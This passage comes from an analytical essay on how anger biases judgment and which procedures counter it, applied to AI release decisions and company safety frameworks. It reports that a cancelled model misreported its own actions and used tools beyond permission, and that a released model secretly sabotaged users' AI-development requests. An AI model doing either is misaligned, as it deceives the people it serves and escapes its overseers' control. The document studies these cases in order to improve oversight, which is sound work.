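A ten-minute wait seems to have had a very large effect, while waiting a whole day changed very little for people playing for cash. This difference may be partly due to chance. Grimm and Mengel had only 42 responders in each condition, and only some of them received low offers, so their percentages could depend on a few people. In the larger experiment, three people out of 94 stopped rejecting the cash offer, and eight out of 112 stopped rejecting the lottery tickets.

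Another explanation is that people become committed to their first answer. Grimm and Mengel's responders waited before giving any answer, while those in the larger experiment had to reverse one they had already given. If so, a company should impose the delay before anyone states a position. But commitment can't fully explain the difference, because Ronald Bosman, Joep Sonnemans and Marcel Zeelenberg found in 2001 that waiting an hour had no effect on rejections.

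*The effects of time delay in reciprocity games* (Neo, Yu et al., 2013) again found fewer rejections after a delay. It found no effect in an investment game, where players decide how much to give back to someone who has trusted them with money. A delay may therefore weaken the urge to retaliate without making people less grateful. However, it may not work by improving people's mood. In the researchers' follow-up study, people were more satisfied after a delay, but more satisfied people were more likely to reject an offer.

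The effect of a cooling-off period may depend more on what people do during it than on its length. *Retribution and emotional regulation* (Wang, Sivanathan and colleagues, 2011) reports five experiments on delay and punishment. Overall, a delay reduced punishment by reducing negative emotions. People who did a distracting task during the delay punished less, but those who dwelt on their feelings punished more. An executive who spends a two-day cooling-off period reading attacks on the company could come back angrier.

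It's also debatable whether accepting a bad offer is an improvement. In Grimm and Mengel's experiment, a proposer who offered €1 could expect about €5.90 (0.66 × €9) if the responder had to wait before answering, compared with at most €5 from an even split. Without the wait, the €1 offer earned nothing. The delay therefore benefited people who made unfair offers. A company that had misled a regulator might likewise prefer the regulator to wait until everyone had calmed down. A delay makes most sense when someone uses it to gather new evidence, such as a test result.

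### Learning to see a conflict from a distance

Reappraisal means changing how you think about a situation to change how you feel about it. *Can Emotion Regulation Change Political Attitudes in Intractable Conflicts?* (Halperin, Porat and colleagues, 2013) tested it in two studies with Israelis. In the first, some participants practised looking at upsetting pictures as a scientist would, coldly and with detachment. Everyone then saw information about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict that was meant to anger them.

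The trained participants gave more support to conciliatory policies, such as letting food and medicine into Gaza whatever the security situation, and less to aggressive ones, such as bombing a building full of civilians to kill one terrorist. The second study measured reactions to a real event, the Palestinian bid for recognition at the United Nations. The training still had an effect one week and five months later. In a release from the Association for Psychological Science, *Reappraisal Defuses Strong Emotional Responses to Israel-Palestine Conflict*, the researchers said they were surprised that so little training could shift views usually considered entrenched.

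Five months is a long time for the effect of such brief training to last, so replications are important. *Emotion Regulation and Attitudes Toward Conflict in Colombia* (Hurtado-Parrado, Sierra-Puentes and colleagues, 2019) repeated the first study with 108 students in the week before Colombia's 2016 referendum on peace with the FARC guerrillas. Training reduced negative emotions by 0.47 standard deviations and anger by 0.36. Support for conciliatory statements rose from 4.56 to 4.88 on a six-point scale, but the rise was significant only on a one-tailed test. Support for aggressive statements hardly changed.

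The researchers also had to turn away 31 people who reported traumatic experiences. This was ethically sensible, but we can't tell from the study whether reappraisal works for people with the strongest personal reasons to be angry.

Medina, Correa and colleagues reported two more successes in *Emotion regulation and attitudes toward FARC-EP ex-combatants and Venezuelan migrants* (2025). Training reduced support for aggressive statements this time, and made people more willing to donate. But the first experiment had only 53 participants, and the instructions came close to suggesting the answers. The researcher demonstrated the technique by describing pictures of child soldiers as a reminder of how important it was to reintegrate them into society. Participants later rated their agreement with statements about helping former fighters, so some may have adopted the researcher's politics instead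 of controlling their anger.

By far the largest test, *A multi-country test of brief reappraisal interventions on emotions* (2021), used photographs about COVID-19 rather than political material. It assigned 21,644 people in 87 countries and regions to one of two kinds of reappraisal or to a control condition, then showed them the photographs. Reviewers had approved the plan in advance. Reappraisal reduced negative feelings about the photographs by 0.39 standard deviations and about the pandemic in general by 0.24. These effects are modest, but the evidence for them is very strong.

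The same experiment also tested whether calmer people would become careless. Reappraisal did not reduce people's intentions to wash their hands or stay at home. This is encouraging for safety committees that want to be less angry but still take safety seriously, although the experiment measured intentions, not behavior.

Reappraisal works less reliably when someone is actively provoking you. *The psychophysiological influence of self- and situation-focused cognitive reappraisal on aggression* found that brief reappraisal instructions reduced neither anger nor aggressive behaviour among students. *Managing emotions in the age of political polarization* (2024) points out that reappraisal takes time and deliberate effort, so it may fail when people are very upset. A chief executive would find it hard to start learning reappraisal just after reading a rival's insult.

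### Writing down estimates before the meeting

None of these methods addresses the effects of group discussion. Discussion made mock juries harsher than their members had been individually, especially when they decided amounts of money, so one remedy is to collect each member's opinion before the discussion starts.

In a 2011 study, Jan Lorenz and colleagues paid 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts such as the number of murders in Switzerland, and let them revise their answers several times. When students could see each other's answers, the answers became more alike and the students became more confident, but the group as a whole did not become more accurate. A committee can therefore reach agreement, and feel more confident because of it, without improving its judgment.

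Discussion can improve a group's judgment. In 2018 Joaquin Navajas and colleagues reported an experiment with a live audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires. Participants answered general-knowledge questions alone, then discussed some of them in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the whole audience's original answers. These questions had right answers and gave nobody a reason to be angry, which may be why discussion helped. It is sensible to collect private estimates before a discussion, so that members can contribute what they know without simply copying whoever speaks first.

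The Delphi method is the best-known form of structured expert elicitation. Experts write down their estimates privately, a facilitator circulates the estimates and the reasons for them without names, and the experts then revise their answers in private. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. Delphi groups were also more accurate than a simple average of individual opinions in twelve studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two.

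False certainty is one of the more consistent effects of anger, and the wording of questions can also reduce it. In 2010 Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues asked experts in ecology and epidemiology for the lowest plausible value of a quantity, the highest, and a best guess. Experts who also had to state how confident they were that the truth lay in their range were noticeably less overconfident. With these questions, an angry official who is sure that a risk is 3% would at least have to say whether 0.5% was plausible.

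Private estimates can't remove a bias that everyone shares. Let σ be the typical error of one person's estimate, n the number of people, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The typical error of their average is then

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If nine people make independent errors (ρ = 0), averaging their judgments cuts the typical error to a third of one person's (σ). If they are all angry at the same company and their errors are correlated at ρ = 0.5, averaging cuts it only to about 0.75σ, and adding 90 more equally angry people would cut it only to 0.71σ. Including a few people who don't share the grievance would then help much more.

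### Scoring separate factors first

Someone who dislikes a company may rate its product as both riskier and less useful than it is. One defence is to score each factor separately and form an overall judgment only at the end.

Daniel Kahneman tried structured interviews as an officer in the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers had been forming a general impression of each recruit, which barely predicted how good a soldier the recruit would be. Kahneman had them ask factual questions about six traits, such as punctuality and sociability, and score each trait before moving to the next. They complained that he was turning them into robots, so he also let them close their eyes at the end and give an overall rating. By his own account, the sum of the six scores predicted performance much better than the old interviews had, and so did the intuitive rating.

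Later research on hiring supports the main lesson. In a 2022 review, Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated that scores from structured interviews, which use the same questions and rating scales for everyone, have an average correlation of 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured interviews. Structured interview scores therefore account for about 18% of the variation in performance, and unstructured ones for about 4%. The structured interviews differed in more than separate scoring, so separate scoring can't explain the whole gap.

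In 2019, Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed a version for major business decisions. A board would agree in advance on which factors mattered, have different people assess each one independently, and discuss them one by one before considering the decision as a whole. This is a plausible extension of the hiring research, but they didn't test it in a controlled experiment with boards.

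An angry chairman could still bias this method by choosing factors on which the disliked company is bound to do badly, or by giving one of them far too much weight. If the same person scores everything, dislike may bias each score. Having one team estimate an AI system's benefits and another independently estimate its risks would at least stop one person's feelings from distorting both.

### Moderated discussion among citizens

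James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, has spent decades running Deliberative Polls. His team recruits a random sample of the public and surveys their opinions. Participants then receive a briefing that advocates on different sides have checked for balance. They talk in small groups with a moderator and put questions to experts who disagree. At the end, each person fills in the same survey again in private.

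In September 2019 more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, health care and three other subjects. Many of the most partisan proposals lost support among the people who had liked them. Support among Republicans for requiring undocumented immigrants to go home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%, and support among Democrats for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from 62% to 21%. Participants also became warmer towards the other party. A control group that answered the same surveys without deliberating did not show comparable changes.

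Robert Luskin, Fishkin and two colleagues later examined how each small group's views on each issue had changed in 21 Deliberative Polls. Across 2,601 such comparisons, they found no routine or strong polarization and, if anything, a slight tendency towards moderation. Fishkin was studying his own method, but the number of comparisons makes it hard to attribute the result to a few convenient examples.

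Without these safeguards, discussion in small groups can make people's views more extreme. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together about 60 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Participants discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions with others from their own city. The liberals mostly became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative.

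The two standard explanations of group polarization suggest why Fishkin's groups avoid it. One is that members hear more arguments for one side than for the other. The earlier jury had ten arguments for severity and two for leniency. If a balanced briefing added eight to each side, the share of arguments for severity would fall from 83% to 64%.

Random selection also helps, because if the public is evenly split, a random group of 12 has only about a 4% chance of leaning ten to two or more in either direction. But the public leans one way on some questions about AI. For example, most Americans think AI is developing too fast, so a random group would usually lean that way, and the briefing and experts would have to supply the other side's arguments.

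The other explanation is that people adjust their views to fit in. Jurors had to agree on a verdict, but participants in a Deliberative Poll don't have to agree on anything, and they give their final answers privately. The moderator also makes it harder for a few angry people to dominate the discussion. Fishkin's polls combine these features, so they can't show how much each one contributes.

Fishkin's laboratory has applied the method to AI. In 2023 it ran a forum for Meta with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They met in video calls with an automated moderator to discuss how chatbots should behave. Most supported letting a chatbot draw on a user's past conversations as long as the user knew. In 2025, in a forum involving several technology companies, the laboratory asked people in India and the United States about AI agents. Participants were more comfortable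 with agents doing low-risk tasks than handling medical or financial matters.

These forums show that ordinary people can discuss fairly technical questions about AI, but they are weak evidence about outrage, because nobody recruited angry people and the companies had an interest in which questions came up. A forum on whether Meta should release a product at all, held a week after a scandal, would be a much harder test. It would also take weeks to organise, which rules the method out for emergencies.

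### Judging cases side by side

*Predictably Incoherent Judgments* found that people judging a case alone compare it only with similar cases. It also tested what happens when people see a different kind of case beside it.

When people considered one case alone, they set higher punitive damages for a bank whose dishonest dealings had cost another bank $10 million than for a company whose pyjamas caught fire too easily and burned a child. This was probably because they started from the $10 million figure. When they saw both cases together, they raised the penalty for harming the child above the bank's. The two rankings can't both be right, and most people would presumably stand by the second.

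The same problem affects legal penalties. American rules at the time capped the fine for a serious breach of worker safety at $7,000 but allowed up to $25,000 for breaking a law that protects wild birds. Each figure might seem reasonable to officials who handle only that kind of case. A regulator angry at an AI company could test a proposed fine by comparing it with fines for similar harm in other industries.

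Comparison also helps with some other biases. Iris Bohnet, Alexandra van Geen and Max Bazerman found in 2016 that people who evaluated job candidates one at a time relied on gender stereotypes, while those who compared candidates chose mainly on past performance. But comparison can make trivial differences look important. Shoppers who see two televisions side by side may pay extra for a slightly better picture that they would not notice at home.

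The biggest weakness is that somebody has to choose the comparison. A company's defender could compare its conduct with a chemical disaster, while an opponent could compare it with a harmless clerical error. An organisation could reduce this problem by choosing several comparison cases before it knows which company it will judge. None of these studies tested whether comparison still works on people who are already furious about one of the cases.

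### Which procedures have the best evidence

The table ranks procedures by the strength of the evidence that they improve judgment in general. The third column shows whether anyone has tested each one on angry judgment.

| Procedure | Main evidence | Tested on anger? | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Scoring separate factors | Many studies of real hiring | No | Biased choice of factors |
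| 2. Private estimates and structured elicitation | Many experiments with known answers | No | Everyone shares the same bias |
| 3. Moderated deliberation | 21 Deliberative Polls | Only indirectly, through hostility between parties | Slow, and the sponsor may set the agenda |
| 4. Process accountability | One direct experiment and a large mixed literature | Yes, incidental anger | Known audience or prior commitment |
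| 5. Reappraisal | Strong for emotions, weak for policy views | Yes | Strong provocation |
| 6. Side-by-side comparison | A few experiments | No | Biased choice of comparison |
| 7. Delay | Conflicting experiments | Yes | Brooding, or having already answered |

Accountability would rank first if the ranking used only evidence on anger, because it is the only procedure here that experimenters have shown to weaken the link between anger and punishment while people were still angry. It ranks below the top three because that finding comes from a single 1998 experiment, and some larger, better-known findings about anger from the same period have held up only partly.

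Very few of these tests used people with real power. Aleksovska et al. (2019) found 266 experiments on accountability up to 2016. Some studied auditors and managers, and one was a field experiment on how police deal with riots, but students are much easier to recruit. Tetlock studied managers in *Cognitive Biases and Organizational Correctives*, but he asked for their opinions of described decisions and did not test whether a safeguard improved their own decisions. Conservative managers tended to be more sceptical of complicated forms of accountability, so some executives may resist the procedures however good the evidence is.

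The hiring research is the main exception, since it followed real interviewers and employees. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned some of a group of officials or executives who were angry about a real decision to one of these procedures and checked who decided better. Such an experiment would be hard to arrange for the release of an AI system, but a company or agency could start with smaller, more frequent decisions, such as whether to suspend a customer's account after a complaint.

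## Safeguards in an AI release decision

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, which lists the abilities that would make an AI model dangerous and the precautions the company will take if a model has them. None of the three seems designed with emotion in mind. Some of their rules would still restrain an angry executive, but others could give her a respectable reason to do what she already wanted to do.

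These frameworks also cover only very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe only if it kills or badly injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Grok's images of undressed people and GPT-4o's flattery fall well below that threshold, so a company needs other rules for decisions about harms like these.

### What the frameworks require

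The table compares OpenAI's framework with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Safeguard | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preset thresholds | Dangerous abilities, described in words | "High" and "Critical" levels, with test scores that suggest a model has reached them | "Critical capability levels", with earlier alert thresholds |
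| Who approves a release | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a deputy, after advice from a safety group | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Outside review | Compulsory for the most capable models if the public risk report leaves out important facts | When "available and feasible" | Where appropriate |
| Written reasons | A risk report every three to six months | Reports on abilities and safeguards before release | A safety case once a model reaches a critical level |

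Thresholds set in advance help because nobody can tailor them to a dispute that hasn't started yet. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under its framework, OpenAI must halt further development at that level until it has specified good enough safeguards. It paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had met the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so.

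However, the thresholds are less fixed than they look. In August OpenAI had also announced that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching levels that were mostly hypothetical in 2023. That is reasonable if the old levels were badly chosen, but a company that changes a threshold as its models reach it loses much of the benefit of having set it early. If a Google model sets off an alert but still seems far from the critical level, Google may respond by moving the alert threshold. Anthropic admits that it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. That leaves only a description of the threshold, which an executive in a hurry would find easier to dispute than a test score.

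OpenAI's reviewers are not very independent. Its leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can decide without them, since the framework says the group can't "filibuster". Experiments on accountability found that people who know their audience's views drift towards them, and members of this group would know if the chief executive hated a competitor. The board can reverse a decision, which is a real check if it hears about it in time. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which does the assessments, and OpenAI's reply that the team still exists.

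Anthropic's arrangement is somewhat stronger because two people have to approve a risk report, though the policy doesn't specify what happens if they disagree. Its chief executive also can't change the policy alone, because the board has to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to hold the company to its public mission. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the governance section of Google's framework "thin" and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgment.

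Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers show that the drafters gave little thought to resentment. A reviewer may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, or a relative, partner or housemate who works there. These rules exclude people who might be biased in the company's favor, but they would allow a former employee with a grudge against it.

Written reasons work best when people know beforehand that they will have to give them. OpenAI's advisers rightly receive the reports on a model's abilities before release. Anthropic's risk reports don't accompany each release, so the company might justify a decision months after making it. But Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and it gives the complete risk report to at least 200 employees. Many of them would notice if the stated reasons differed from those they had heard at work.

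OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents even earlier, before they continue any major run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It describes full safety cases, the kind aviation uses, as an aspiration.

None of the frameworks lets an ordinary employee stop a release. Staff at Anthropic can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. OpenAI has a procedure for raising concerns too. These protections are useful after someone breaks a rule, but less useful at a meeting where everyone follows the rules and the chief executive is too sure that the risk is small.

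### What a rival's release can change

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all left themselves room to take fewer precautions if their competitors do. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Google reasons that if similar models are already public and have few protections, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if the company is clearly ahead of its competitors and can't show that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

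There is a good argument for such clauses. In the model of deployment, *p* should be the extra chance of harm that a release causes, which may be small if anyone can already get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Anthropic adds that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite accepts that Anthropic had given the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did to resist the Sirens. TheZvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its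 word. Whether or not it did, one advantage of an unconditional promise over a conditional one is that it holds however its makers feel about their competitors at the time.

A conditional promise requires somebody to judge the competitor, and grievance could bias that judgment. Suppose a rival's safeguards stop 90% of dangerous requests, but people at a company who despise the rival think those safeguards stop only 70%. They could weaken their own safeguards from 99% to 75% and sincerely believe that their company was still the more careful one. Their safeguards would then let through 25% of dangerous requests instead of 1%.

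A low opinion of competitors can keep one of Anthropic's safety commitments from taking effect. The company commits to matching its competitors' level of safety if it has strong evidence that all those with highly capable models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. A leader who thinks a rival is dishonest will seldom find the evidence strong enough. Dario Amodei may have been right about the safeguards in OpenAI's Pentagon deal, but a safety commitment should not depend on a judgment he made within hours of losing his own contract.

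The conditions attached to the clauses therefore matter a great deal, and OpenAI's are the most demanding. Before lowering its requirements, it has to confirm rigorously that the other company's release has happened and conclude that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It also has to announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the comparison. An angry executive who had privately convinced himself that a rival's safeguards were worthless would find it harder to persuade the rival's own engineers in public.

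Anthropic requires its board and the Trust to approve a risk report if comparison with competitors is a major part of the decision to go ahead. Google's clause has no comparable conditions and treats competitors' protections as one of several factors in an internal assessment. None of the three companies is known to have lowered its safeguards out of resentment, and commercial pressure is a more likely reason to do so.

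### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release in late September. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal account based at least partly on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was less lazy, but it had got worse in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

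Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within the limits of its task and stopping it from giving up at obstacles. Someone who looked only at how much work the model finished might well have released it. OpenAI had made roughly that mistake with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, but this time it measured the bad behaviour and acted on it.

It is less clear whether a preset threshold made the difference. The 2025 framework sets thresholds for a model's capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. Deception appears there mainly as something that could undermine other safeguards. OpenAI may have set a failing mark for dishonesty elsewhere, or its staff may have seen the results and decided they were bad enough to act on. Deciding after seeing the results protects less against anger, because the decision depends on who makes it and their mood at the time.

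Researchers who commented for Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of Oxford also approved, but wanted independent oversight and a way for outsiders to learn how companies make these decisions.

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone at OpenAI was angry when it made this decision. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI can give up a planned release when tests go badly, but much weaker evidence that it could do so a day after a public insult. Judging by its number, the model also appears to have been an update rather than a new generation, so OpenAI probably gave up less by cancelling it than it would have by cancelling GPT-6.

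### Waiting periods

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Wright (2026) explains in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* that the company wants to slow the approach of AI systems that improve themselves without human oversight. Anthropic also delayed the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 employees from that work to safety and security projects. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

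In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a law requiring frontier companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Neither wait is a cooling-off period, and neither directly delays a public release. But the 14-day rule could still protect against anger, and unlike most cooling-off rules, it applies to every new frontier model, so nobody has to notice that the chief executive is furious, or tell him so, before it starts. Two weeks should also outlast most bursts of anger, since the effect of hostile posts on X users' emotions seemed to fade within days. The rule would do little about a grievance as old as the one between Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

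If a law made every company wait, the longer wait could also help by giving leaders less reason to feel resentful or anxious to catch up. During a voluntary wait, they have to watch their rivals carry on, which might strengthen both feelings. Time pressure seems to be one of the causes of competitive arousal, and a shared rule would reduce it for all companies at once.

As with any delay, either wait will achieve more if people spend it on extra tests than if they spend it brooding.

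### A committee after an insult

In an invented example, seven people at an AI company have to decide whether to release a model six weeks early. The previous day, a rival's chief executive told a large audience that the company's engineers were second-rate. The benefit *B* of an early release is 10 and the loss *L* from a serious accident is 500, so early release is worthwhile only if the probability *p* of such an accident is below 2%.

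In an open meeting, the chief executive reads out the insult and asks whether anyone objects to releasing on Monday. Nobody collects private estimates first. The second column of the table shows what those estimates would have been.

| Member | Private view before the open meeting | View after the open meeting | Private view in the structured process |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executive | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
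| Head of sales | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Head of product | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Head of research | 1.8% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Lawyer | 2.2% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Head of security | 3.0% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Safety tester | 4.0% | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| **Median** | **1.8%** | **1.0%** | **2.4%** |
| **Net value of release** | **+1** | **+5** | **−2** |

Four of the seven members start with estimates below 2%, so the group leans towards release and hears more arguments for it. The lawyer and the head of security don't want to seem timid the day after an insult, so they lower their estimates too. The median falls from 1.8% to 1.0% and the value of release rises from +1 to +5, although nobody has learned anything new about the model. The committee might have asked for another test when the value was +1, but now a test looks like a waste of two weeks, and the company releases on Monday.

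Now suppose that the company had adopted the following rules a year earlier.

1. Each member receives a memo that refers to "a competitor" and leaves out the insult.
2. Each member privately writes down an estimate of *p*, a plausible range and the reasons for it. Two people from another department estimate *B*.
3. The chair circulates the estimates and reasons without names. The members discuss them, then revise their estimates in private.
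4. The company waits 14 days before any early release, and uses the time for whichever test would do most to change the estimates.

The median is now 2.4%, and releasing on Monday has a value of −2. The written reasons also include a point that got lost in the open meeting. The safety tester's estimate is high because nobody has checked whether the model behaves differently when it has access to a customer's email. The head of research puts *p* at 1% if the model passes that check and 3.8% if it fails, and thinks the two results are equally likely, which gives his estimate of 2.4%. Since this is also the median, the committee agrees to use his figures for planning.

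The company can run the check during the wait. If the model passes, release is worth 10 − 5 = +5. If it fails, the company holds the model back and gets 0. The average is +2.5, and if a two-week delay reduces the value by 0.5, waiting is worth +2. The wait is valuable because of the check, without which the committee would face the same two options two weeks later.

The procedure looks good with these numbers because the example assumes that the insult lowered everyone's estimates. The evidence for that effect is mixed, especially for bad events. If the insult instead made people overrate the benefit, only the separate estimate of *B* would reveal the mistake.

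Removing the rival's name from the memo is also the least tested step. Everyone on the committee would have seen the news and could guess who "a competitor" was. The change might still help by keeping the insult off the agenda and prompting members to ask whether they would release early if the competitor were a company they had no quarrel with. If all seven members remain furious, their private estimates will all reflect that anger. Replacing two of them with people from outside the company would probably reduce the bias more than any change to the memo.

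Even the choice between mean and median can matter. The mean of the seven private views before the open meeting is 1.99%, which puts the value of release almost exactly at zero, while the median puts it at +1. A chief executive who could choose afterwards would pick whichever favoured Monday, so the rules should also specify in advance which to use.

### A government buyer and a campaign

A government buyer is more likely to be angry at the company whose product it is judging, and the bias would then probably go the other way. For example, a ministry might be considering an AI system to sort benefit claims just after the supplier's founder called the minister incompetent in a television interview. Officials who watched the interview put *B* at 8 and *p* at 2%, for a value of −2. A separate team that tests the system without knowing who made it puts *B* at 10 and *p* at 1%, for a value of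 +5.

Hiding the supplier's name would be a mistake if the supplier had once concealed a fault, because its record would then be evidence about *p*. A third official could separately record how much that evidence should raise the estimate of *p*. If she raises it to 1.5%, the value is +2.5 and the ministry should still buy. The remark about the minister should not raise the estimate. Whoever writes the risk assessment should finish it before the minister announces a decision, and should not be negotiating with the supplier, as Emil Michael was with Anthropic. A court may eventually notice if these rules are broken, but only if the supplier sues.

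Government purchases usually take months, so waiting another fortnight would add little. Sudden bans are the greater danger. A ministry could suspend a product at once but let the suspension expire after 30 days unless an official who had no part in the original decision justifies it in writing.

Waiting creates a different problem for campaigns. Suppose a chatbot appears to have encouraged a teenager to hurt himself. If a campaign stays silent for 14 days, journalists will have moved on. It can avoid this by separating its reaction from its demand. On the first day it can say that it is appalled, give the facts it has confirmed and call on the company to preserve its records. Its organisers can then take another two or three days to decide whether to demand a recall, an outside investigation or a ban.

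During those days, each organiser could privately write down a preferred demand, how much harm it would prevent, its chance of success, and what evidence would make them withdraw it. They could also draft the demand with the company's name blank. If they would ask for a ban on a company they have fought for years, but an investigation of one that funds safety research, something other than the incident is affecting their judgment. It might be a good reason, such as a history of similar incidents, in which case they should include it in the demand.

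The campaign can do all this without hiding its anger, which may be both justified and persuasive. It only needs to use the private drafts to decide what to ask for.

### What the safeguards cost

All of these steps take time, and some dangers require a faster response. OpenAI's framework has a fast track, which lets its advisory group process a report urgently if a risk of severe harm develops quickly. A simpler rule would let one senior safety officer withdraw a model within an hour but require the full procedure to release it again. OpenAI began withdrawing the sycophantic update three days after releasing it, and a mandatory two-week wait would have left users with it for much longer.

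This asymmetry isn't always right, because a late release can also do harm. A model that finds security flaws could help defenders repair them before attackers get a similar model. If each day of delay leaves hospitals open to attack, the decision should account for that harm, and 14 days may be too long. An angry official could also abuse the power to stop products quickly, so emergency bans should expire.

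Procedures meant to restrain anger, such as taking the median estimate, can also silence people who are right to be alarmed. If the safety tester in the example had raised her estimate from 4.5% to 50% because she had watched the model break into a customer's account, the committee's median would have stayed at 2.4%. Her written reasons therefore matter more than her number. The company could let any member with a specific factual concern pause a release until someone answers it in writing, with a limit of a few days so that one person can't block the release indefinitely.

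A culture that distrusts anger is similarly dangerous. An engineer may be shouting because three managers have ignored her test results. If the committee tells her to come back when she has calmed down, it makes the error Srinivasan and Spring warn about, and it may also miss the most useful information anyone has brought to the meeting. Anthropic's promise not to stop former employees from raising safety concerns in public would let such an engineer raise hers if she left.

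The last problem, and the hardest to detect, is that a company can go through every step after its leaders have already decided, and then point to the paperwork. The chief executive chooses the committee, the committee chooses the tests, and a consultant supplies the outside opinion. Wright reports that critics suspect something like this of Anthropic, whose safety measures they see as cover for monopolistic ambitions. Their best evidence is that in June 2026 Anthropic released a model that secretly altered users' requests for help with building AI systems, so that the help would be worse. Anthropic said it had made "the wrong trade-off", apologised and made the restrictions visible. A company might have done this because it feared self-improving AI or because it wanted to hinder competitors, and users could not tell which because the changes were secret.

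Outsiders can check how often a procedure has changed a decision. Suppose one planned release in ten deserves a refusal. A committee that caught them all would approve 40 in a row only about 1.5% of the time (0.9^40 ≈ 0.015), so 40 straight approvals should make people suspicious. The count is only a rough guide, because a company may drop bad models before they reach the committee, or stage an occasional refusal of something it had little interest in releasing. Dated records are harder to fake. If the members' private estimates and reasons are dated before the chief executive's first message about Monday, an auditor can check whether the committee decided anything. Anthropic already commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. That review doesn't judge whether the decisions were good, but it could easily include a comparison of the dates.
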